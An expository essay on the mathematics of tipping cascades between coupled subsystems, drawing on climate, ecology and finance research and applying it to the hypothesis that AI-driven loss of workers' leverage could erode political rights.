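# Tipping cascades among interacting subsystems

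## Tipping points, couplings and cascades

A tipping cascade is a chain of abrupt changes in which one part of a system shifts to a new state and causes another part to shift too. Climate scientists study such chains among ice sheets, ocean currents and forests, ecologists among lakes and reefs, and economists among banks. In principle, the idea also applies to societies. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humans lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step as AI replaces them in each. Writers on this hypothesis suspect that if a country's workers lose their bargaining power, so that a strike no longer costs employers or the treasury very much, that loss alone makes political rights easier to lose. In the theory of tipping points, rights are easier to lose if a smaller push is enough to end them.

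### One subsystem and its threshold

The theory begins with a single subsystem, which means a part of a larger system with a state and dynamics of its own: an ice sheet, a bank, a country's politics. One number, x, stands for its state, and the standard model describes how that number changes over time:

dx/dt = −x³ + x + a

The left side of the equation is the speed at which the state x changes. On the right side, a is the forcing, the outside pressure that moves the subsystem towards a shift (warming for an ice sheet, nutrient runoff for a lake). The term +x is a self-reinforcing feedback that pushes x higher when it is above zero and lower when it is below zero. The term −x³ pushes x back towards zero. Its effect is small near zero but outweighs that of +x once x rises above 1 or falls below −1.

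Without forcing, the two terms cancel at x = −1, 0 and 1. The subsystem can rest at −1 or 1, where small disturbances die out, but at 0 even the slightest disturbance grows. This is often pictured as a ball in a landscape with two valleys and a ridge between them. Forcing tilts the landscape. In *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026) describe tipping in these terms. The valley that holds the ball disappears, and the ball has to move to another one.

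The subsystem rests wherever dx/dt is zero, that is, wherever a = x³ − x. Along the lower state, x³ − x reaches a maximum of √(4/27), about 0.385, at x = −1/√3, or about −0.58. When the forcing a exceeds this threshold, or tipping point, the lower state no longer exists and x climbs to roughly 1.15. Raising the forcing from 0 to 0.38 moves x by less than 0.4, but raising it by another 0.01 moves x by almost 1.8. The value 0.385 applies only to this equation. Klose, Karle and colleagues (2019), in *Emergence of cascading dynamics in interacting tipping elements of ecology and climate*, give the general formula. If the two terms carry coefficients, −βx³ + αx, the threshold is 2√(α³/27β), so a stronger self-reinforcing term raises it and a stronger counteracting term lowers it.

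*Dynamics of Tipping Cascades on Complex Networks* (Krönke, Wunderling and colleagues, 2019) examines how a tipped subsystem returns to its original state in a version of the same model. As the forcing falls, the subsystem stays in its new state well past the point at which it tipped. It returns only when the forcing reaches −0.385 in the equation above, which is the tipping value with its sign reversed. This property is called hysteresis. If political rights behaved this way, restoring workers' bargaining power to its level on the eve of the collapse would not be enough to restore those rights.

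There is some reason to expect two stable states in society too. *Coupled catastrophes* (Brummitt, Barnett and D'Souza, 2014) collects models of business cycles, poverty traps, currency crises, bank failures and revolts that all share the basic shape of this equation. In the economist Timur Kuran's model of revolutions, which the paper summarises, people weigh their private beliefs against the damage to their reputation from voicing them, so many citizens may support a government in public while opposing it in private. If private opinion drifts slowly, for instance after an economic downturn, public behaviour changes little until the stable state of public support disappears and open opposition spreads suddenly. Brummitt and colleagues note that their equation simplifies models that are already simplifications, and they point to models of protest that contain no such threshold.

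A subsystem can also tip without its forcing ever reaching the threshold. Hastings and colleagues list other causes of tipping, including random fluctuations, a single large shock, and forcing that changes too fast for the subsystem to keep up.

### Links between subsystems

Now add a second subsystem, with state y and a forcing b of its own. Brummitt and colleagues connect it to the first by one extra term:

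dy/dt = −y³ + y + b + σx

A link, or coupling, is an influence of this kind, in which the state of one subsystem enters the dynamics of another. Its direction is from the driving subsystem, described by x, to the driven one, described by y, because x appears in the equation for y but y does not appear in the equation for x. Its sign is the sign of σ. If σ is positive, the link is destabilising, because the jump of x from a negative to a positive value adds to the pressure on y, which then tips under a weaker forcing of its own. If σ is negative, the link is stabilising, because the same jump reduces the pressure on y. The link's strength is the magnitude of σ. A system's coupling structure is the set of all its links, with their directions, signs and strengths.

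For the question about workers and rights, x would measure labour's leverage, meaning the influence people have because firms and governments need their work, taxes and service. The driven subsystem would be the state. Even the sign of the link is open to argument. It may be destabilising, because workers who can no longer strike have lost a means of punishing a government that curtails the vote. But it would be stabilising if the same loss sent them into parties and street movements that defend the vote more fiercely, as it might. A second link may run the other way, since a state that bans unions weakens labour.

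The term σx makes the influence proportional to the state of the driving subsystem. Brummitt and colleagues chose this form for its simplicity, but real influences need not be proportional. Hastings and colleagues warn that a more complicated link, or just one more subsystem, can introduce new types of tipping, and that most existing mathematics covers two or three subsystems with one-way links.

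### Three patterns of cascade

Researchers have used the word "cascade" loosely. In *What do we mean, 'tipping cascade'?*, Klose, Wunderling and colleagues (2021) used a small experiment on the model to distinguish these uses. They linked two identical subsystems in both directions, held the forcing on the second constant, and slowly raised the forcing on the first past its threshold. They then repeated the run twice, each time with the second subsystem closer to its own threshold.

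A two-phase cascade occurred in the run where the second subsystem was furthest from its threshold. The first subsystem tips, and the pair then settles into a stable state in which the second has not tipped. The second tips only if the forcing rises further, so halting the rise at that point stops the cascade halfway. A possible example is the transition from the Eocene to the Oligocene, about 34 million years ago, when the ratio of oxygen isotopes changed in steps. As carbon dioxide slowly declined, the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north, may have shifted first and the Antarctic ice sheet afterwards.

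In a domino cascade, the second subsystem is close enough to its threshold that the tipping of the first also tips it, without further external forcing. The intermediate state, in which only the first subsystem has tipped, is no longer stable, but it still affects the path the pair takes to the new state. Once such a cascade has begun, it is very hard to stop.

When the second subsystem is very close to its threshold, both tip together, and an observer cannot tell which tipped first. Klose and colleagues call this a joint cascade. Hastings and colleagues suggest that the rapid loss of about half the coral cover on Caribbean reefs may be an example.

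The patterns also differ in how much warning they give. A subsystem near its threshold usually recovers more slowly from small disturbances, and its fluctuations become larger and more alike from one moment to the next. In a two-phase cascade, these signs jump in the second subsystem during the pause, though a similar jump can occur when no second tipping follows. A domino cascade has no clear pause, and Klose and colleagues found that the signs in the second subsystem stay flat beforehand, so it may tip unexpectedly.

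A two-phase cascade from labour to politics would be hard to recognise. For a time, perhaps for years, workers would have no leverage but citizens' rights would be intact. The country would look the same as one in which labour had no effect on politics.

Klose and colleagues point out that some authors use "cascade" only when one tipping causes the next, while others apply it to any sequence of abrupt shifts. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions*, hold that the two-phase pattern does not require causation. The narrower meaning is the useful one for labour and rights, where the question is causal. By that standard, a two-phase sequence counts as a cascade if the second subsystem would not have tipped under the same forcing if the first had not.

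### Cascades and common drivers

Two subsystems may also tip because the same outside pressure, called a common driver, acts on both. In *Cascading regime shifts within and across scales*, Rocha, Peterson and colleagues (2018) used common drivers as the control case in a large comparison of regime shifts, the ecologists' term for large and lasting changes such as a forest turning into savannah. They took 30 types of shift from a database of more than 300 case studies, drew each as a network of causes and feedback loops, and compared the networks pair by pair.

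In their terms, a domino effect is a one-way dependence in which part of one shift's feedback loops also helps cause the other shift. For example, nutrient pollution in coastal waters often precedes the loss of oxygen there. A hidden feedback runs both ways and appears only when joining the two shifts' causal networks closes a loop that neither contained alone. In driver sharing, the same outside cause appears in both networks. Climate change, for example, acts on both tropical reefs and the Arctic, so shifts in the two places may coincide without either affecting the other.

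In 45% of the pairs, Rocha and colleagues found at least one plausible domino effect or hidden feedback. The finer breakdown, over 870 pairs once direction counts, looks like this:

| Connection between two regime shifts | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Shared drivers only | about 35% |
| Domino effect only | about 4% |
| Hidden feedback only | about 2% |
| Two kinds of connection | 28% |
| All three kinds | 10% |
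| None found | 19% |

Few of these pairs are thus linked without also sharing a driver, and where a cascade is possible, a common driver is often present. According to *Contagious collapses*, the Stockholm Resilience Centre's summary of the study, the study included a link in a network if a single reviewed paper gave some evidence for a causal relation. The 45% figure therefore reflects routes along which a cascade could travel, and the study does not estimate how strong they are or how often one shift has set off another.

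The order in which subsystems tip does not show whether one caused another to tip. Two unlinked copies of the equation for a single subsystem will tip in sequence if the same slowly rising pressure acts on both, but the second always receives 0.1 less of it. The first tips when the pressure reaches 0.385 and the second when it reaches 0.485. An observer who saw them tip in the same order every time might well conclude that the first had caused the second to tip. Hastings and colleagues call this quasi-cascading. It can arise where ecosystems lie along a gradient, so that each has a slightly higher threshold than its neighbour. They add that a gradual rise in pressure, a random fluctuation and a sudden step can all produce the same sequence of shifts.

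The Arab Spring, the wave of protests that began in Tunisia in December 2010, is a real political example of the same difficulty. Rising food prices may have pushed many countries past their thresholds at once, or protesters in one country may have inspired those in the next. Brummitt and colleagues tested both explanations against the dates on which protests began. Unemployment was the best predictor, with protests starting about three days earlier for each additional percentage point, but the relation was only borderline significant and accounted for only a quarter of the variation. Consumer food prices had no predictive value. Contagion had some support, since 11 of the 20 countries with protests bordered a country where protests had started earlier, more than would be expected if the dates were random. The same test on Facebook friendships gave a weaker result. The border pattern fits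 either explanation, however, because neighbouring countries tend to be similar and a common driver could affect them at about the same time.

Better evidence of a cascade would show that the driven subsystem tipped under a forcing it would have withstood alone. This requires either an estimate of its threshold in isolation or a comparable case in which the forcing was the same but the first subsystem did not tip. Without either, even tipping in very close succession is weak evidence, because the same forcing could have tipped both subsystems independently. For example, a deep recession could break the unions through mass unemployment and separately bring to power a government that rules by decree. Bargaining power and political rights would then vanish within a year or two of each other, even though the first loss did not contribute to the second.

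Climate science and finance have the most developed models of cascades because researchers can put numbers into the equations. Physics describes how an ice sheet loses mass and how fresh water slows an ocean current, researchers can switch a link on and off in a simulation, and records of past climates contain actual shifts. Banks owe one another definite sums, and a bank becomes insolvent when its losses exceed its capital, so both the link and the threshold can be measured in money. No comparable data exist for the influence of a threatened strike on a parliament. The climate numbers are still less certain than the equations suggest. Fang and colleagues report that estimates of thresholds and link strengths rest heavily on expert judgement, and the review *Climate tipping point interactions and cascades* (2024) identifies crucial gaps in knowledge about how the subsystems interact.

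## How one subsystem's tipping moves another's threshold

A link between two subsystems produces a cascade only if the tipping of the first lowers the threshold of the second below the existing forcing. Brummitt and colleagues worked out exactly how far the threshold moves when the link is one-way.

### The threshold formula

Call the driving subsystem X and the driven one Y, whose state follows dy/dt = −y³ + y + b + σx, with b as its own forcing. Brummitt and colleagues assume that the forcings change far more slowly than the two states do. X then has time to settle, so σx is for the moment a fixed number, and it adds to b just as extra forcing would. A linked Y therefore tips when the sum b + σx, rather than b alone, exceeds 0.385. Its threshold, measured in its own forcing, is

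0.385 − σx

For labour and political rights, x is close to −1 while workers have leverage and close to 1 once they have lost it. Similarly, y is close to −1 while political rights are intact and close to 1 once they are lost. The forcing b stands for everything else that endangers political rights, such as a war or a government that expects to lose the next election.

Suppose that σ is 0.1. When X is under no forcing, x is −1 and Y's threshold is 0.485, compared with 0.385 for an isolated Y, so an intact X makes Y harder to tip. As the forcing on X grows, x rises to −0.577 and Y's threshold falls to 0.443. Then X tips, x jumps to 1.155, and Y's threshold drops to 0.269. This drop accounts for about four fifths of the total fall. Someone who had measured Y's threshold throughout the long decline of X would have seen it fall by about 0.04 and would have had little reason to expect a sudden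 further drop of 0.17.

A stabilising link moves the threshold the other way. If σ is −0.1, Y's threshold is 0.327 just before X tips and 0.500 just after, so X's tipping makes Y safer. Klose and colleagues, who analyse the same equations in their work on lakes and ice sheets, call tipping facilitated when the driver's state lowers the threshold and impeded when the driver's state raises it. In this model, a destabilising link impedes Y's tipping until X tips and facilitates it afterwards, and a stabilising link does the opposite.

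The result is a theorem about these equations, and only parts of it carry over to other systems. Klose and colleagues argue that the equations capture the qualitative behaviour of any system with the same kind of threshold. That would include which way a threshold moves and how suddenly, but not values such as 0.269. The result also assumes slow forcing. Hastings and colleagues describe how a fast change can shift the whole landscape of valleys before the ball can follow, leaving it on the wrong side of a ridge even though its valley never disappeared. This might happen to a country that lost most of its jobs within a few years, and the formula would then understate the danger.

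### The window for joint tipping

X's tipping lowers Y's threshold from 0.443 to 0.269. If Y's own forcing is between these two values when X tips, it was below the old threshold but is above the new one, so Y tips as well.

Below the window, X tips and Y stays where it is. With b at 0.2, for example, Y would need another 0.07 of forcing to follow. But Y is now more fragile: before X tips, a shock must push y up by about 0.77 to tip it, and afterwards a push of 0.40 is enough. Random fluctuations are also more likely to tip a subsystem that is close to its threshold, as Hastings and colleagues note. A country whose rights have survived the loss of labour's leverage could therefore lose them in a crisis about half as severe as it would have taken before.

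Above the window, Y tips first, even though X is the driver. With b at 0.46, Y is safe while x is −1, because its threshold is then 0.485. But when the forcing on X reaches about 0.33, x has risen to −0.75 and Y's threshold has fallen to 0.46, so Y tips while X is still in its original state. In a country under that much pressure, the erosion of labour's leverage would be enough to end political rights, and an observer who dated the two collapses would conclude that political rights had collapsed first.

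The width of the window is σ times the distance that x jumps, which is √3, or about 1.73. A link twice as strong therefore gives a window twice as wide:

| Link strength σ | Y's threshold just before X tips | Y's threshold just after X tips | Width of the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.443 | 0.269 | 0.173 |
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.154 | 0.346 |
| 0.3 | 0.558 | 0.038 | 0.520 |
| 1/3 | 0.577 | 0 | 0.577 |

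Both edges move, and the lower edge moves twice as fast as the upper one because x lands twice as far above zero as it was below. When the strength σ reaches one third, the lower edge reaches zero, and Y follows X without any other pressure. At weaker strengths, some other pressure has to bring Y part of the way. In this model, the loss of labour's leverage would end political rights by itself only if σ exceeds one third. It could finish off rights already under strain at any σ above zero, given the right amount of strain.

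A cascade can also be welcome. Brummitt and colleagues apply the window to a conjecture by the economist Paul Krugman about two trading economies, both in recession. If one booms, it buys more from the other, which may lift the other out of recession too. In the model, this happens only if the second economy is already close enough to recovery, and the window specifies how close.

The same calculation applies when X drives several subsystems at once, provided that none of them affects the others or X. Each subsystem has its own window and tips when X does if its forcing lies inside that window. If labour's leverage supports both the state and culture, X would be their common driver, and the two could collapse together without either having harmed the other.

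### Hopping over a subsystem

Suppose Y drives a third subsystem, Z, through a link of the same strength. If Y and Z are both close to their thresholds, X tips Y, which then tips Z. Brummitt and colleagues found that Z can also tip after X does even if Y does not, which they call hopping.

Hopping is possible because Y moves a little even when it does not tip. With σ still at 0.1 and Y's own forcing at 0.2, below the window, y rests at about −0.919 just before X tips and about −0.767 just after, still firmly in its original state. Z's threshold is 0.385 − 0.1y, so this shift lowers it from about 0.477 to 0.462. Z tips if its own forcing lies between those two values.

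The band is only 0.015 wide. Had Y's own forcing been 0.3, Y would have tipped, and Z's threshold would have fallen from 0.469 to 0.268, opening a window 13 times as wide. Hopping becomes likelier as Y approaches its threshold, because the same push moves a less stable subsystem further. But even at the edge of Y's window, the band for Z is only 0.029 wide, so with weak links hopping requires Z to be already close to tipping. The band widens quickly as the links get stronger. At σ = 0.2 its maximum width is 0.081, nearly three times as much, because the influence passes through two links and both are stronger.

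Many older models of cascades rule out hopping. In a standard threshold model, each unit has either failed or not, and one that has not failed passes nothing on. Brummitt and colleagues point out that hopping needs units that can exert at least three levels of influence, and they compare the intermediate subsystem to a person who carries a disease and infects others without falling ill. They also draw a lesson for finance, where regulators pay most attention to large, central banks. A modest deterioration at such a bank might bring down a small one on the periphery. They suggest, but do not test, that something like this may have happened after the 2008 crisis, when hundreds of small American banks failed but few large ones did. Their test on the dates of the Arab Spring protests, which also looked for hops, gave only circumstantial support.

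In the social case, X could be labour's leverage, Y the state and Z culture. Suppose that workers lose their leverage and the government, while keeping elections and courts intact, becomes slightly less willing to fund public broadcasting or protect journalists. If independent media were already close to collapse, that slight change could push them into it. A study that recorded only whether the state had tipped would miss the connection between labour's loss of leverage and the media's collapse. It would also need to measure changes in the state that fell short of tipping.

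### Links in both directions

Labour and politics probably support each other, since citizens who can vote also help to defend the right to strike. With links in both directions, the model has in general no exact solution of the kind that the one-way link allows, because neither state can be worked out before the other. The exception is a pair of equal subsystems with the same forcing a and the same σ in both directions. As long as they stay in step, x equals y, and each obeys

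dx/dt = −x³ + (1 + σ)x + a

This is the equation for a single subsystem with a stronger self-reinforcing term. Its threshold is 0.385 × (1 + σ)^1.5, or 0.444 for σ = 0.1. Each subsystem alone would have tipped at 0.385, so mutual support lets both withstand about 15% more forcing, but both tip together when the threshold is crossed.

The link that provides this extra protection can also spread a sudden loss. Suppose the common forcing is 0.3 and an unrelated event, such as a lost general strike, tips one of the two subsystems. Without the link, the second would not tip, since 0.3 is below its threshold of 0.385. With the link, the first subsystem's tipping adds about 0.11 to the pressure on the second, raising the total to about 0.41, so the second tips too. This happens whenever the common forcing is between about 0.275 and 0.444. A mutually supporting pair is thus better than two separate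 subsystems at resisting slow pressure but worse at containing a sudden loss. Which matters more depends on whether the threat is gradual, as writers on gradual disempowerment expect, or sudden.

The links between two subsystems can also have opposite signs. The main example of Klose and colleagues is the Greenland ice sheet and the Atlantic overturning circulation. Meltwater from Greenland weakens the circulation, a destabilising link, while a weaker circulation brings less heat north and cools Greenland, a stabilising link. With both strengths set at 0.2, Klose and colleagues found that both subsystems can tip although neither has reached its isolated threshold. In their equations, the link from the circulation to the ice is negative and so is the state of the intact circulation, so their product is positive and pushes the ice sheet towards tipping. If the circulation's own forcing is 0.2,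 Greenland tips at about 0.19, half its isolated threshold. Greenland's tipping then adds about 0.23 to the pressure on the circulation, which tips as well.

When Klose and colleagues made the two opposing links much stronger, the pair had no stable state across a wide range of forcings. Each tipping led to the next reversal, so the two subsystems oscillated indefinitely. A political counterpart would be a country where the loss of labour's leverage destroys political rights, repression then drives workers back into organising, their recovered leverage restores the rights, and the restored rights let the organisations decay again. The model allows such a cycle only if each influence is strong enough to overcome the stability of the subsystem it acts on.

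### Whether an intact driver protects

In all of these calculations, the influence of X on Y is σx, which is negative while X is intact. If the link is destabilising, an intact X therefore keeps Y further from its threshold. Klose and colleagues point out that, in their model, a Greenland ice sheet that has begun to melt but has not yet tipped still pulls the ocean circulation away from its threshold, although meltwater should push the circulation towards it. They suggest that a different link could correct this.

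Wunderling, Donges and colleagues (2021), in *Interacting tipping elements increase risk of climate domino effects under global warming*, used such a link. They replaced σx with

σ(x + 1)/2

At x = −1 this expression is zero, so an intact driver has no effect on Y. It rises as soon as X begins to move and reaches σ at x = 1. Wunderling and colleagues explain that they add the 1 so that whether the influence is destabilising or stabilising depends only on the sign of the link, not on the driver's state. We call this the offset link, and the σx of the earlier calculations the plain link.

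The two are closer relatives than they look. Multiplied out, the offset link is (σ/2)x + σ/2, which is a plain link of half the strength plus a constant pressure of σ/2 on Y. An offset link with σ = 0.2 therefore produces the same jump as a plain link with σ = 0.1, but every threshold is lower by exactly 0.1:

| Situation | Plain link, σ = 0.1 | Offset link, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Y's threshold with X intact (x = −1) | 0.485 | 0.385 |
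| Y's threshold just before X tips | 0.443 | 0.343 |
| Y's threshold just after X tips | 0.269 | 0.169 |
| Joint threshold of two equal subsystems linked both ways | 0.444 | 0.344 |

The choice between plain and offset links reverses the result in the last row. With plain links, the two equal subsystems stabilise each other and tip later than an isolated one, whose threshold is 0.385. With offset links, they tip earlier than an isolated one, because each starts pushing the other towards tipping as soon as it weakens. Greenland also no longer tips early, since an intact circulation no longer pushes the ice sheet towards its threshold.

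Because the two links differ only by a constant, an observer cannot tell which is right from watching X and Y without also knowing Y's own forcing on a scale fixed in advance. The number 0.385 is Y's threshold while the driver is intact under the offset link, but under the plain link it is Y's threshold when x is zero, at the top of the ridge between the two valleys, where an unforced X cannot rest. The offset link is therefore the better choice wherever researchers have estimated a threshold with the driver in place. If they estimated Greenland's threshold by assuming that the Atlantic circulation runs as it does today, then adding the influence of an intact circulation, as the plain link does, counts that influence twice. The plain link suits a threshold estimated by studying Y without any driver, as with a lake that no other lake drains into.

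Researchers still use both the plain and the offset link. *Basin stability and limit cycles in a conceptual model for climate tipping* (2020) uses plain links between five climate subsystems, while *Tipping in an adaptive climate network model* (Bdolach, Kurths and Yanchuk, 2025) uses the offset link for six. *Effect of higher-order interactions on tipping cascades on complex networks* (2025) uses the plain link but starts every subsystem at a state of zero, so the links at first contribute nothing, much as with the offset link. It also adds three-way links, in which the influence on one subsystem depends on the product of two others' states. With such a link, the loss of labour's leverage might endanger political rights only if, for instance, the independent press has also collapsed.

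For a society, choosing between the plain and offset links means taking a position on what sustains political rights. The plain link fits the view that governments respect rights partly because workers could otherwise bring the economy to a halt. Rights can then survive pressures that would have destroyed them if labour had never had any power, and losing this protection is part of the danger when workers lose their leverage. The offset link fits the view that constitutions, courts and habits sustain rights, and that the loss of leverage adds a new pressure. For example, a government that no longer depends on workers' taxes has less reason to listen to them. On this view, leverage has no effect on the threshold while it is intact.

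The two views differ on what happens when labour and politics become more closely tied, for example when a country gives unions a formal role in government. Under the plain link, a larger σ makes rights safer while leverage lasts and more exposed once it is gone. Under the offset link, a larger σ never makes them safer. The views also require different comparisons between countries. Suppose a country has a plain link of 0.1 and a forcing of 0.42 on its rights. An isolated state would have tipped under that forcing, so comparing this country with one where labour never mattered would suggest that the loss of leverage played no part. Yet this country's rights would have survived had leverage lasted, because the threshold was still 0.443 just before X tipped. The right comparison is with a similar country that kept its leverage, but few such pairs exist.

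In *The role of coupling and timescales for interacting tipping elements*, Ritchie, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025) examine both a linear link and a localised one, which is strong only over part of the driver's range. With a localised link, Y's forcing may exceed its threshold temporarily, and whether Y tips then depends on how fast it responds compared with X. Such a link would suit the idea that the upheaval of mass job loss endangers democracy more than a settled society where few people work.

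### Undoing a cascade

If both subsystems have tipped, restoring X does not necessarily restore Y. Because of hysteresis, Y returns at a separate threshold, when its own forcing falls below −0.385 − σx. The link shifts this threshold by the same amount as the tipping threshold. Klose and colleagues call such a return back-tipping and found that it occurs mainly when the link is strong and Y's own forcing is low.

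If Y tipped along with X under the plain link with σ = 0.1, and its own forcing is still 0.3, X's return does not bring Y back. When the forcing on X falls to −0.385, X drops back to −1.155, and Y's return threshold rises from −0.443 to −0.269. This makes Y's return easier, but its forcing of 0.3 is still far above the threshold. In this example, workers would have regained all their leverage, but political rights would still be gone. Restoring those rights would take either strong pressure in their favour from another source or a much stronger link, with σ at about 0.6 if b stays at 0.3.

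Y can follow X in both directions while its own forcing stays constant only if σ exceeds one third, the same strength at which X can tip an otherwise unforced Y. At σ = 0.4, Y tips and recovers with X if its own forcing is between −0.077 and 0.077. If σ is below one third, every cascade that X can start leaves Y tipped after X has recovered, unless something else relieves the pressure on Y. The claim that political rights would return with labour's leverage therefore requires as strong a link as the claim that losing that leverage would end those rights even in an otherwise untroubled country.

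Under the offset link, the driver's recovery helps Y even less. Once x is back at −1, the link contributes nothing, and Y returns only when its own forcing falls below −0.385, however strong the link is. This case did not arise for Wunderling and colleagues, because they only raised the temperature in their simulations and left out back-tipping.

Mutual support also makes a cascade harder to undo. The two equal subsystems that tip together at 0.444 return together only at −0.444, whereas an isolated subsystem returns at −0.385. Both before and after tipping, each subsystem keeps the other in the state they share.

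Klose and colleagues illustrate a chain of subsystems with three lakes in a row, where nutrients flow downstream and excess nutrients turn clear water turbid. They set both links at 0.2, the nutrient forcing on the first lake at 0.4, and the forcing on the other two at 0.2. The first lake tips because 0.4 exceeds its threshold. The second and third then tip under about half the forcing that either could have withstood alone. Cleaning up the first lake afterwards would not clear the others, because a link of 0.2 is too weak to restore a lake that still receives its own nutrients. Preventing the cascade is easier, because the second lake's threshold is about 0.5 until the first lake tips. Klose and colleagues also report that a negative link in the chain keeps the tipping from spreading to all three lakes.

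## The order and speed of tipping

The threshold formula compares a driven subsystem's threshold before and after its driver tips, and treats the tipping as instantaneous. In reality, a coral reef takes years to tip and a large ice sheet takes millennia. Ritchie and colleagues worked out how the result changes when the two subsystems respond at different speeds.

A cascade is called accelerating if the driven subsystem responds faster than its driver, and decelerating if it responds more slowly. A cascade from the Greenland ice sheet to the Atlantic overturning circulation is accelerating, because the ocean responds faster than the ice. A cascade in the opposite direction would be decelerating.

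### Seven possible sequences

In their analysis, tipping starts when the pressure on a subsystem crosses its threshold and finishes when the state comes close to its new resting point. Seven sequences are then possible, provided that the driver tips:

| Sequence | Accelerating cascade | Decelerating cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Only the driver tips | Possible | Possible |
| The driven subsystem starts after the driver has finished | Possible | Possible |
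| The driven subsystem starts during the driver's tipping and finishes after it | Possible | Possible |
| The driven subsystem starts first, and the driver starts before it has finished and finishes last | Possible | Possible |
| The driven subsystem finishes before the driver starts | Possible | Possible |
| The driven subsystem starts and finishes during the driver's tipping | Possible | Impossible |
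| The driver starts and finishes during the driven subsystem's tipping | Impossible | Possible |

One tipping can fit inside another only if it is the quicker of the two.

Which sequence occurs depends largely on the strength of the link. Ritchie and colleagues slowly raised the forcing on the driver from zero to twice its threshold and forced the driven subsystem only through the link. They began with a linear link, whose effect is proportional to how far the driver has moved from its original state. On the scale of the earlier equations, this link is σ(x + 1). If the driven subsystem is fast, only the driver tips when σ is below about 0.17. The familiar domino sequence, in which the driven subsystem tips after the driver has finished, occurs only between 0.17 and 0.18. From there up to about 0.9, the driven subsystem tips while the driver is still tipping, and at higher strengths it starts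 before the driver.

With a linear link, response times affect when the driven subsystem tips but not whether it does. Once the driver has settled in its new state, its push is permanent, so even a very slow subsystem eventually tips if the push exceeds its threshold. Hastings and colleagues note that a slow subsystem may remain in its original state for a very long time after the driver has tipped.

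This delay can leave time to stop a cascade by restoring the subsystem that tipped first. In an earlier example, with a plain link of 0.1 and a forcing of 0.3 on Y, restoring X after both had tipped did not bring Y back. However, X's tipping raises the total pressure on Y to only 0.416, barely above the threshold of 0.385, so y moves very slowly at first. If X is much faster than Y, y takes about 10 time units to reach the point beyond which restoring X would no longer stop Y from tipping. One time unit is the time in which a small disturbance to an unforced subsystem shrinks to about a seventh of its size. If that is a month for Y, there is less than a year to restore X, and if it is five years, there is about half a century.

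### Pushes that last only as long as the transition

With a localised link, response times also affect whether the driven subsystem tips. In Ritchie and colleagues' example, the push is about 2% of its maximum before the driver moves and 7% after it has settled. If the push briefly exceeds the driven subsystem's threshold while the driver is moving, a fast subsystem usually tips, but a slow one can often avoid tipping.

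A subsystem can survive such an overshoot because it doesn't move immediately when it loses its stable state. In the landscape picture, the valley has disappeared but the ball has only begun to roll. If the valley returns before the ball passes the point where the ridge re-forms, the ball rolls back.

How long a subsystem can stay over its threshold depends on how far over it is. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, derived the limit for a forcing that rises slowly past the threshold, peaks and falls again:

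d × R × t² ≤ 16

R is the greatest distance above the threshold, t is the time spent above it, and d depends on the subsystem. For the standard equation, d is about 6.9, so R × t² must not exceed about 2.3. An overshoot that peaks 0.1 above the threshold can safely last about 4.8 time units, and one that peaks a quarter as high can safely last twice as long.

They tested the law on a simple model of the Indian summer monsoon, which shuts down if the region reflects more than about 53% of incoming sunlight for long enough. The modelled monsoon recovered from a temporary rise to 55% but not from a slightly longer rise to 56%. The law is an approximation for small excesses. According to *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024), the safe time shrinks faster than the law predicts when the excess is large. Random fluctuations also mean that there is no sharp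 limit between safe and unsafe overshoots, only a probability of tipping.

A slower driver can be more or less dangerous to the subsystem it pushes, depending on what sets the strength of the push. *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (Sinet, Delmeire and colleagues, 2026) extended the law to linked subsystems and distinguished two kinds of temporary push. If the push depends on the driver's position, a driver that moves half as fast pushes equally hard for twice as long, which is more dangerous. If the push depends on the driver's speed, the same slower driver pushes only half as hard and may never bring the driven subsystem to its threshold. Meltwater is a push of the second kind, because its flow is the rate at which an ice sheet loses mass.

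### Why warning signs fail

In *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025), Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues tested whether a slowing recovery from small disturbances can predict tipping in a driven subsystem 20 times as fast as its driver. They estimated the recovery rate from the subsystem's fluctuations and extrapolated its trend to see whether the rate would approach zero within a set period. They compared the forecasts for 100 simulated runs that tipped in that period with those for 100 that did not.

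The forecasts for the driver were good when tipping was close and the period was short. Forecasts for the driven subsystem were worse but still useful when the link was linear. When the link was localised, they were no better than guessing unless the driver was already tipping.

The method fails because it extrapolates a trend that does not yet exist. Until the driver moves, the driven subsystem hardly changes, whether or not it is about to tip. The pressure on it then rises during the driver's transition, so any warning comes on that timescale, even if the original forcing has been building for much longer. More data from the driven subsystem would not help. The driver may give its own warning, but this does not show whether the link is strong enough to tip anything else.

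### Two ice sheets and one ocean current

The Atlantic circulation offers a case in which timing changes even the sign of an influence. Sinet, von der Heydt and Dijkstra (2025), in *Meltwater from West Antarctic ice sheet tipping affects AMOC resilience*, simulated the collapse of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets in CLIMBER-X, a climate model of intermediate complexity. (AMOC is the standard abbreviation for the circulation.) They prescribed each ice sheet's meltwater as a flow that rises and falls over a chosen period, and varied the length of the West Antarctic collapse and its delay relative to Greenland's. Four of their experiments were:

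| Greenland collapse | West Antarctic collapse | Atlantic circulation |
|---|---|---|
| Over 3,500 years | None | Collapses after about 1,100 years, later recovers |
| None | Over 700 years | Weakens but does not collapse |
| Over 3,500 years | Over 700 years, starting 200 years after Greenland's | Weakens, then stabilises without collapsing |
| Over 3,500 years | Over 700 years, starting 2,600 years after Greenland's | Collapses, then recovers earlier |

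Meltwater from Greenland or West Antarctica weakens the circulation when it acts alone, but the two together can prevent a complete collapse. West Antarctic meltwater spreads north and shuts down the sinking of dense water at high latitudes sooner than Greenland's meltwater would have. The circulation continues in a weaker form, with sinking farther south. The currents that would normally carry Greenland's meltwater to the southern sinking sites have also weakened, so much of that water stays near Greenland. As the West Antarctic flow declines, the water at the southern sites becomes saltier and denser, which keeps the weaker circulation going.

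West Antarctic meltwater can prevent the collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation only at certain rates and delays. Sinet and colleagues found that the West Antarctic ice sheet had to collapse within about 1,100 years, and its meltwater had to peak roughly 1,000 years before Greenland's. Other combinations hastened the circulation's collapse, postponed it or delayed its later recovery. When the Greenland ice sheet collapsed over 1,000 years instead of 3,500, West Antarctic meltwater could postpone the circulation's collapse slightly but not prevent it.

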